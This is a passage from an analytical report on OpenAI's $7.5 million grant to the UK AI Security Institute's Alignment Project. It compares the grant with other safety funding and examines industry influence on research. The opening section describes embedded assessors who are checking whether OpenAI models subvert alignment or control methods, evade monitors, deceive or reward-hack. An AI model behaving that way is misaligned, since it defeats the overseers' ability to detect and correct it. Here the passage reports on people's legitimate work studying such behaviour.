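- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
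- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is using its own software to analyse what happens inside models during training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that Apollo will investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether difficult tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. A reassuring answer to one question is much less useful without answers to the others. For example, if OpenAI found no subversion during internal use, that might only mean that its monitors couldn't recognise it.

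The assessors have far more access than the Alignment Project's grantees. Transluce can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Apollo can examine training data and earlier versions of a model.

Critics instead compared the arrangement with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Huo that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but agreed that their access fell short of Altman's promise.

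OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control of its report, but that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the report would omit a serious problem found only in those models.

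The unredacted version does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, joined that committee in September. Apollo has a different safeguard. It can tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

It makes sense to count the assessments as access rather than grants. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only compute, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, but he did not report a fee. Apollo has received money for a separate project from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributed.

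### The OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation controls the OpenAI company and also owns part of it. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Comparing the $7.5 million grant with this figure would be misleading, because the figure is the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, not its budget.

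The Foundation's spending is a better guide. In March 2026, its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The money was for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for preparing society for the risks of AI. Taylor named model safety as one of the first areas of the resilience programme, along with biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. He wanted to support independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems.

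Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company's research staff to run the programme. In June, he added cybersecurity as a fourth area in *Resilience in the Age of AI* and compared AI with electricity. Electricity caused fires and deaths when it first reached cities, and became safe through insulated wires, building codes and independent testing laboratories. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had expected the benefits of AI to depend mainly on solving technical alignment, but that he and his colleagues now saw alignment as "only one part of the puzzle".

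This view affects how much of the money might reach research like the Alignment Project's. Zaremba's plans for model safety include alignment science, institutions that evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in use. Of these, only alignment science clearly overlaps with what AISI funds.

Zaremba said the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them soon, but he did not say how much was for model safety. About 6% of the total would be enough to match OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. An equal split between the four areas would give model safety about $32 million, more than four times OpenAI's grant. But there is no particular reason to expect an equal split, and biosecurity projects that need laboratories and equipment could easily cost more.

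Around the end of September, the latest resilience programme news on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was still Zaremba's June essay, and the page listed no grants for model safety. The Foundation gave more detail about its funding in other areas. Two weeks earlier, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) had announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 community organisations that would share another $50 million.

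The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 is little help in judging its support for safety work. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, an average of no more than about $205,000 each. Much of the money probably went to community groups, since the Foundation launched a first $50 million fund for them in 2025 and did not appoint Zaremba until March 2026.

The Foundation's spending has grown quickly since. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of *New York Times* reporting. The grants for resilience, health data and community groups, plus $100 million for life sciences in April, total about $405 million. The other $595 million or so could include more money for model safety, but the Foundation also funds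 work on jobs, farming and several other subjects.

The Foundation may therefore already fund much more outside safety research than the company does. But there is no confirmed figure for its model safety funding to compare with the $7.5 million, and no public list of recipients to show whether any of that funding supports alignment research.

### Did the company or the Foundation pay?

Neither OpenAI nor AISI has said which legal entity made the $7.5 million grant, but it was more likely the company than the Foundation. OpenAI's announcement never mentions the Foundation, and AISI lists "OpenAI" as a backer. Taylor also did not mention the Alignment Project when he set out the Foundation's plans for model safety about a month later, although a recent grant to 60 research projects would have been an obvious example.

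None of this is conclusive. AISI could be using "OpenAI" as a short name for the whole group. The announcement appeared on the company's website, but so did the page for the Foundation's first fund for community groups. Taylor may have left out grants that came before the new programme.

Tax records could eventually show whether the Foundation or the company paid for the grant. US charities have to report the grants they make, but the Foundation's filing that became public in December 2026 covers 2025, before OpenAI announced the grant. The filing for 2026 will probably appear in late 2027. If it lists a payment to Renaissance Philanthropy or the British government for alignment research, the Foundation paid. If it doesn't, the company almost certainly did, unless the money is due in a later year.

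If the grant counts as charity rather than company spending, it is a very small part of a programme with $25 billion promised for curing diseases and AI resilience.

The answer matters less in working out who made the decision, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's restructuring. Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation describes itself as a separate organisation with its own charitable work.

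### What is different about this grant?

The table lists the programmes in roughly chronological order. The amounts are not all comparable, because some include other donors' money and some cover subjects besides alignment.

| Programme | Amount | Who pays | Who selects | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI ran the programme | $100,000 to $2 million per grant, or a $150,000 student fellowship |
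| AI Safety Fund, late 2023 | Over $10 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and philanthropies | Meridian Institute managed the fund, then the Frontier Model Forum | Project grants, recently averaging about $455,000 |
| Alignment Project grant, February 2026 | $7.5 million | OpenAI, probably the company | AISI's assessment panel and selection board | Normally £50,000 to £1 million per project, with optional compute |
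| OpenAI Foundation's model safety grants, 2026 | Undisclosed part of more than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Not yet public |
| Safety Fellowship, September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI | OpenAI | Stipend, compute, credits and a mentor |
| Research on AI and children, November 2026 | $2 million | OpenAI | Not public | Support for shared measurement tools |
| Embedded assessments, November 2026 | No grant announced | OpenAI covers Transluce's compute and workspace | OpenAI agreed terms with each assessor | Access to models, records and some staff |

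OpenAI had less say over the Alignment Project's research than over most of these programmes. OpenAI chooses the Safety Fellows and assigns their mentors, and it can reject individual members of Transluce's team. AISI had already done the equivalent work for the Alignment Project when OpenAI joined, and the grantees report to AISI.

Like the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund had an outside organisation between the companies and the researchers while the Meridian Institute managed it. But the companies helped establish that fund and could influence its purpose from the start. The Alignment Project is also unusual because a government institute chooses the research, though that institute may have its own biases, such as a preference for work that regulators can use.

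Giving up this control has a drawback. A Safety Fellow can ask an OpenAI mentor whether a problem occurs in practice, and Goodfire's findings go directly to people who can change a training run. But an economist with an Alignment Project grant may produce a result that nobody at OpenAI reads. The fellowship and the assessments would be better ways for OpenAI to improve its own models quickly.

OpenAI's other programmes also differ in the research they support, which is mostly experiments on AI models or tests of what they can do. The Fast Grants welcomed people from outside alignment but focused mainly on problems in machine learning. The fellowship accepts social scientists and privacy specialists, although it favours empirical work. Only the Alignment Project set out to recruit complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists to work on questions from their own fields, and it gives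 most of them longer than the fellowship's five months.

This difference matters for OpenAI's argument that the field needs uncorrelated research. The embedded assessments can show whether OpenAI's current methods work, but they can't supply an alternative if those methods fail. A theory of incentives for AI agents might supply one, although it would take longer and could easily produce nothing useful. Neither kind of support can therefore easily replace the other, and comparing their costs would not settle which is more useful.

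Some of the amounts can be compared directly. If Schmidt Futures paid for at least half of the Fast Grants, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is at least 50% larger than its contribution to that programme. It is probably also larger than OpenAI's share of the AI Safety Fund, because matching it would have required OpenAI to provide about three-quarters of the fund's $10 million, which is unlikely given at least seven other donors. The $7.5 million is therefore probably the largest sum that the OpenAI company has publicly committed to independent alignment research.

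The Alignment Project's total funding of £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That is more than three times as large as the Fast Grants and roughly three times as large as the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of it, so most of the difference in size comes from the other backers.

Support can also be measured in researchers' time, which allows comparison with programmes that have no published budget. Apollo's six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or two person-years. The ELLIS Institute's grant from the Alignment Project, one of 60 projects, pays for five people for two years, or ten person-years. However, Apollo's team can study models that the ELLIS researchers can't, and with the right training records it might need only a few weeks to answer a question about OpenAI's models that outsiders could not answer in ten years.

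## How large is the grant beside other money for alignment research?

OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is small compared with the largest philanthropic grants for AI safety, and tiny compared with OpenAI's spending on its own business. But at a university, it could pay for about a dozen small research teams for two years.

### Other funders

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people), according to an overview of funders on Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking. That is about 47 times OpenAI's grant, but much of it paid for work other than alignment research.

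Using a narrower definition, Transformer estimated that the same organisation funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. OpenAI's grant would have been more than 60% of that. Because this estimate and the broader one count different things, they don't show how fast alignment funding grew, but they suggest that $7.5 million was a more substantial sum when AISI was planning its fund than it is now.

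Other companies also pay for outside research. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and others have offered $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, which deals with the problems that arise when many AI agents interact. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people to spend four months on safety research with a mentor from the company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time, according to Anthropic. The programme therefore serves partly to recruit staff for Anthropic, which the Alignment Project does not do for OpenAI.

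Anthropic has not published the programme's total cost, so these figures are rough. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for compute and, according to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a stipend of $3,850 a week. Over four months that comes to about $127,000 per fellow, or $25 million for 200 fellows if the terms were the same throughout. At that rate, OpenAI's grant would pay for about 59 fellows. The estimate leaves out the mentors' time, which may be the most valuable part.

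| Funding | Amount | Compared with OpenAI's $7.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and field-building commitments, 2025 | $351 million | 47 times |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | 14 to 21 times |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024 | £59 million (about $79 million) | 11 times |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, over two years | Over $70 million | 9 times |
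| The whole Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 5 times |
| Commitments to FAR.AI from several funders, 2025 | Over $30 million | 4 times |
| Anthropic Fellows, early 2025 to autumn 2026 | About $25 million (estimate) | 3 times |
| Multi-agent safety call | $10 million | 1.3 times |

Redwood Research and FAR.AI are nonprofits that do technical safety research. Redwood's grant appears in the Manifund overview, and FAR.AI announced its funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Some of the money in the table overlaps, because Coefficient is also one of FAR.AI's main supporters.

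There is no reliable yearly total for alignment research alone. The closest substitute is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists what 11 philanthropic funders gave in 2025 or expect to give in 2026. These amounts total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. OpenAI's grant equals 0.4% of the 2026 total.

The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient and $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The bulletin got the Longview figure by doubling a half-year number. Another $250 million is a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity and children. Some money may be counted twice if one funder gives through another. The bulletin leaves out AISI and other government funders.

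Most importantly, the total covers policy work, campaigns and training as well as research. If only a tenth of it went to alignment research, that would be $180 million, and OpenAI's grant would be about 4% of that. But Resolution's grant alone could account for most of the $180 million, so alignment research probably receives more than a tenth of the total, and OpenAI's share is probably lower than 4%.

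### Resolution

Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded, announced its grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The $52 million that is not guaranteed depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution said the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. The Alignment Project took more than five months from its first deadline to announcing its grants.

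Irving has left AISI. Resolution's launch post still described him as AISI's chief scientist, but when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June, Irving talked about AISI's safeguards team as it was "before I left". The podcast introduced him as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist.

Resolution wants better reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One such reason would be an "asymptotic guarantee", its term for a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour as rare as required, given enough data and training time. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then make real training fit those assumptions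 as closely as it can.

In the second part of the plan, AI models would propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, while experienced researchers decide which problems to pursue. Resolution thinks theory makes this automation safer because researchers can reject bad results by mathematical argument as well as by experiment. In its words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". It also admits that automation may not work in time.

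This approach could help with AI debate, for example. A theorist might prove that two debaters do best by being honest, but the proof is useless if training never makes them honest. Resolution wants game theorists to work on such problems alongside specialists in how neural networks learn. The Alignment Project funds both kinds of specialist, but in separate universities, and Resolution argues that groups which exchange ideas only every six months will have very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks it could arrive in only two or three years, although he told Reed that 10 to 20 was also possible.

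Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and says it will pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. If the guaranteed $108 million supported an average of 60 people for three years, Resolution would spend $600,000 per person per year, including compute. At that rate, OpenAI's $7.5 million would fund it for about two and a half months.

### OpenAI's own resources

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so its adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably because that figure includes costs the adjusted one excludes.

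These figures come from a leak, and OpenAI was much smaller when it made the grant. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. For each amount, the table shows how long OpenAI would take to receive or spend $7.5 million.

| OpenAI's finances | Amount | Time to reach $7.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | About $5.7 billion | Just under 3 hours |
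| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Adjusted operating costs, July to September 2026 | About $20.9 billion | About 48 minutes |
| Projected cash burn for 2026 | $45 billion | About 1 hour 30 minutes |

The last row comes from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the money its business brings in. The grant added less than 0.02% to OpenAI's cash burn for the year. OpenAI's losses gave it a reason to watch its spending, and its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. It also had $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini's source.

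Comparing the grant with OpenAI's valuation is more dramatic but less useful, because a valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, and OpenAI can't spend it on research. The company was close to a deal at a valuation of $850 billion when it made the grant, and by November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It has since lowered its target.

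The cost of AI tools is a better comparison because it concerns research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, $7.5 million would cover 3,125 researcher-days of AI use, or about 12 people for a year of 250 working days, excluding their salaries and the cost of training any models.

The most informative comparison would be between the grant and OpenAI's spending on its own alignment research. OpenAI says it invests heavily in that work but does not publish an amount.

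### What the money buys in a university

Coefficient Giving recommended $140,000 for Daniel Brown, a professor at the University of Utah, to study how to verify that an AI system is aligned with human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research*. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant would pay for 53 awards of that size.

The average Alignment Project grant is larger, at about £450,000. Here is how a British university might spend one over two years. The prices are invented but meant to be realistic.

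| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| One postdoctoral researcher, including overheads | £180,000 |
| Two doctoral students working on the project | £140,000 |
| A fifth of a professor's time | £60,000 |
| Compute | £50,000 |
| Travel and software | £20,000 |
| Total | £450,000 |

This team has three full-time researchers, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would support about 36 people across 12 teams. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays for five people over the same period, so some real teams are larger.

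This budget is short on compute. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £50,000 is about $67,000, which would cover 28 days of AI use by one median OpenAI researcher. If AISI divided the full £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000 more, or roughly $4,600 a month for the whole team over two years. A single Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month for compute.

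This is workable for a professor who proves theorems with pen and paper, but a team that wants to train models or run AI agents all day will have to ask for a larger grant or hire fewer people.

### Is the fund a rounding error?

Quinn criticized the fund's size most directly. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into faster AI development, and questioned how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the British government were taking the effort.

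OpenAI could clearly have afforded a much larger grant. The whole fund, including every backer's money, would cover less than four hours of the company's operating costs in the third quarter. One-thousandth of its revenue at the current rate would be $50 million a year, more than the entire first round.

Most of the money going into AI development pays for chips, data centres and electricity, and alignment research doesn't need to match that spending. Quinn's criticism is strongest as a comment on OpenAI's priorities. To show that the fund was too small to be useful, Quinn would also need evidence that more money would have produced much more good research.

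The grant was large for this fund, at about a fifth of the total, but that mostly reflects the fund's small size.

Theoretical research is cheap, though perhaps slow, when people do it without AI models. Irving told Reed that theory is badly underexplored because AI companies have succeeded so often by trial and error, which suggests that researchers could still find neglected ideas with a modest sum. Theory is more expensive when AI models do much of the work. Resolution plans no large training runs, yet it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if its methods succeed.

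The third reply is that the field has enough money and lacks people or good proposals. Grantmakers argued about this in public for much of 2026. In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, had regularly seen good proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Hazell thought the field was still far from the point where money or ideas would be the main limit.

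Coefficient made a similar case when it advertised for staff in May. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) predicted that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without them the money "will just sit in an account for another year". Both authors had an interest in making the job sound important, and several readers were unconvinced.

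The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well. If he was right, Coefficient could have spent $50 million with very little investigation. In reply, lukeprog gave several reasons why good organisations might still have gaps in their budgets: some want to depend less on Coefficient, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. Of these reasons, only the wait for review reflects a shortage of grantmakers.

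Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, tried to test the claim by estimating that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants. That was 28 people per grantmaker, which did not seem like too many to handle. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio ignores people who would join the field if someone funded them. Much of Coefficient's work is now thinking up new organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than reading applications.

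In July, Aaron Scher raised the objection most useful for judging OpenAI's grant. He argued that a funder with plenty of money but few strong applicants does not obviously need more grantmakers, because hiring them helps only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. He had not seen convincing evidence that they can. An older comment by Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, partly supports him. Favaloro agreed that the organisation had too few grantmakers, but had been surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund.

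The Alignment Project's first round is a fair test of these claims. AISI received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so plenty of people wanted to do the work, though it is unclear how many of the rejected proposals were good enough to fund. AISI certainly needed staff time to assess and improve proposals.

The shortage of people who can assess proposals makes OpenAI's grant look better in one respect, because OpenAI funded a list that somebody had already assessed. By lukeprog's estimate, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would need up to three months to direct $7.5 million, and OpenAI needed hardly any of that scarce time. But if other funders did have unspent money, OpenAI's money was the easiest part to replace, because a philanthropist with a large budget and too few proposals could have asked AISI for the same list.

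The evidence for a shortage of experienced researchers is stronger. Resolution says a lack of people who can lead new teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money well, and admits that it may make this worse by recruiting such people itself. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision. The Alignment Project does more to increase the supply, because it pays established economists, statisticians and physicists to work on alignment, some for the first time, and they can train their own students.

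OpenAI's contribution is a larger share when measured in people than in money. The 36 researchers in the hypothetical budgets would be about 3% of Abramovitch's 1,400, while the grant is 0.4% of the philanthropic money expected in 2026. But some of the 36 would be students, and some might have worked on alignment anyway.

Small grants can also have large effects if they reach the right people early. Hazell quotes Berger on a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some Stanford students ran as a side project. The programme grew into MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger chose a success, and most grants of that size don't lead to anything similar, but $7.5 million could pay for 30 of them.

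The grant will probably look even smaller beside other funding in a few years. Stan reported that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November, raising $81 billion according to Landymore, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Only part of that giving would go to AI safety, but 1% would be $400 million a year, more than ten times the Alignment Project's first round.

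## Can research that an AI company helps pay for be independent of it?

Research can be mostly independent of a company that helps pay for it if the company gives up enough control. A funder can shape research by choosing the projects, controlling publication, setting the agenda, or leading researchers and their institutions to hope for more money. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project seems to protect independence well in the choice of projects and fairly well in the agenda. Publication and future money are harder to judge from the public documents.

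| Route of influence | How it could work | OpenAI's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | The company funds researchers whose methods suit it | OpenAI says it had no influence on AISI's selection |
| Controlling publication | The company delays or blocks unwelcome results | AISI sets limits case by case, and OpenAI's terms are not public |
| Setting the agenda | The company steers researchers towards convenient questions | AISI wrote the agenda before OpenAI joined |
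| Hope of future money | Researchers avoid offending a possible donor | Possible, because OpenAI runs other programmes |

For decades, tobacco companies influenced research by choosing which projects to fund. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 of spending over $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers usually decided which proposals to fund, and they rejected those that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

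A company can get a similar result less crudely by funding scientists whose methods already favour it and then leaving them alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose 100 teams each publish one paper a year on whether a product is safe. Half use a method that finds a fault 60% of the time, and half use one that finds a fault 20% of the time, so 40 of the 100 papers report a fault. If the company gives the second group enough money to publish three papers each, 60 of the 200 papers report a fault, or 30%. The research now looks more favourable to the company, although no scientist has changed a method or hidden a result.

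OpenAI had little opportunity to influence which researchers were funded, because AISI had already assessed the proposals when the company joined. OpenAI did choose which fund to support, and it could have declined to support a programme it disliked. But supporting a fund with 60 projects gives a company much less control than selecting the researchers itself.

The UK AI Security Institute gave applicants two slightly different answers about publishing their work. In one, it told them to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results, and in the other, to ask their Research Sponsor. The first is awkward advice for someone in a pooled fund, who may not know which backer is paying.

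Control over publication is most dangerous when the company also controls the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study of the 2020 US election in which Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but it later emerged that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content on its platforms, some during the study period.

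OpenAI gives the Alignment Project's researchers no unreleased models or company data. This limits what they can study, but it also gives OpenAI less leverage over them because it has little to take away. A published sentence saying that OpenAI can't review or delay results would remove most of the remaining doubt. OpenAI made a similar promise in October 2026 to outside groups that work on its AI-generated mathematics, giving them independence over their conclusions, according to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026).

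The fund's agenda also predates OpenAI's involvement. AISI published its two main research questions in summer 2025, and its research priorities page still listed the same two after OpenAI joined. However, companies were involved from the start, as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers.

Alignment is already the part of AI safety that companies like to fund. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that corporate research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. A fund for alignment adds to this imbalance even if AISI runs it with complete independence.

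Other industries have used research as a distraction. Coca-Cola funded work on obesity and lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer. Alignment research is still very different, because it starts from the possibility that the companies' own products could become dangerous. But it tends to treat this danger as a technical problem, and someone who thinks companies should stop building such systems might consider that convenient for OpenAI. AISI also accepted non-technical proposals, but only if they fitted its priorities.

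The hope of future money is the hardest influence to remove. The Alignment Project may hold another round, although AISI has called one unlikely in 2026. A researcher whose grant ends in 2027 could also apply for an OpenAI fellowship, or perhaps for money from the OpenAI Foundation. Universities and AISI might also want more money from OpenAI. Donors can punish institutions by withdrawing support, and Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Imperial Tobacco, which stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

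Pooling the money reduces this pressure, because researchers have less reason to please a donor if they don't know whose money they got. But then they also can't declare their connection to that donor when they publish.

### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from research on drugs and medical devices, where company-funded studies have been compared with others. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

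The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored ones did.

| Compared with other studies, company-sponsored studies had | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
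| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |

The result on harms is too uncertain to be useful. The other two are fairly clear, and poor methods do not seem to explain them. Company-sponsored studies were about as good as others on most standard checks, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the difference may be innocent, for example if companies mainly test drugs they already expect to work. The Cochrane team thought its findings pointed to an industry bias that the usual checks miss.

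Most of these comparisons divide studies into those with and without company money, but the Alignment Project is funded by both companies and others. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes trials with mixed funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). The difference could be because other funders dilute a company's influence, or because companies pay the whole cost of testing their most promising drugs.

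The sponsor's interests matter as well. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of drugs that lower cholesterol. The company-sponsored studies found smaller benefits than the others. One plausible reason is that a company wants to know whether a drug will fail before it pays for trials in people. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that gap could be due to chance.

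OpenAI's interests in alignment research are probably mixed in the same way. It needs to know whether a safety method works, because a failure could harm its customers and its business. It also benefits if the public believes its methods work. Any pressure on researchers is therefore more likely to affect how they describe their results than the results themselves.

### Evidence from technology research

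Studies of technology companies have mostly counted financial ties. They don't show how often company money changed a finding.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the public CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from one of these companies at some point. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When the search also included jobs and support during graduate school, the figure for the ethics group rose to 32 of 33.

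These percentages leave out the 118 professors with too little public information. The overall figure would be 29% if none of them had taken such money and 73% if all of them had. MIT, Stanford and Toronto all have Alignment Project grantees, so OpenAI's money is going to places where company funding was already common.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identifies funders from each paper's acknowledgments, which are more direct evidence of funding than an author's employer. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The difference may arise because companies fund stronger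 researchers, and citations don't show whether a paper is right. But if company-funded work gets more attention, a company's choice of topics has a larger effect on the field.

The most detailed recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found that 49% of the papers had ties recent enough to require disclosure under the journals' rules, but only 20% disclosed any. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Editors and reviewers had ties too. When the researchers included those, they estimated that only about one paper in five was free of industry ties.

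They also found that ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This could be because companies steered attention from their products to their users, or because they funded people who already studied users. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

The most practical lesson for the Alignment Project is to disclose funding sources. If AISI published which backer pays for each project, readers could compare the projects OpenAI funds with the rest, and grantees could name the company in their papers. Grantees might then feel more pressure to please OpenAI, but keeping the funding ties hidden would be worse.

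### Do findings about drug trials apply to mathematics?

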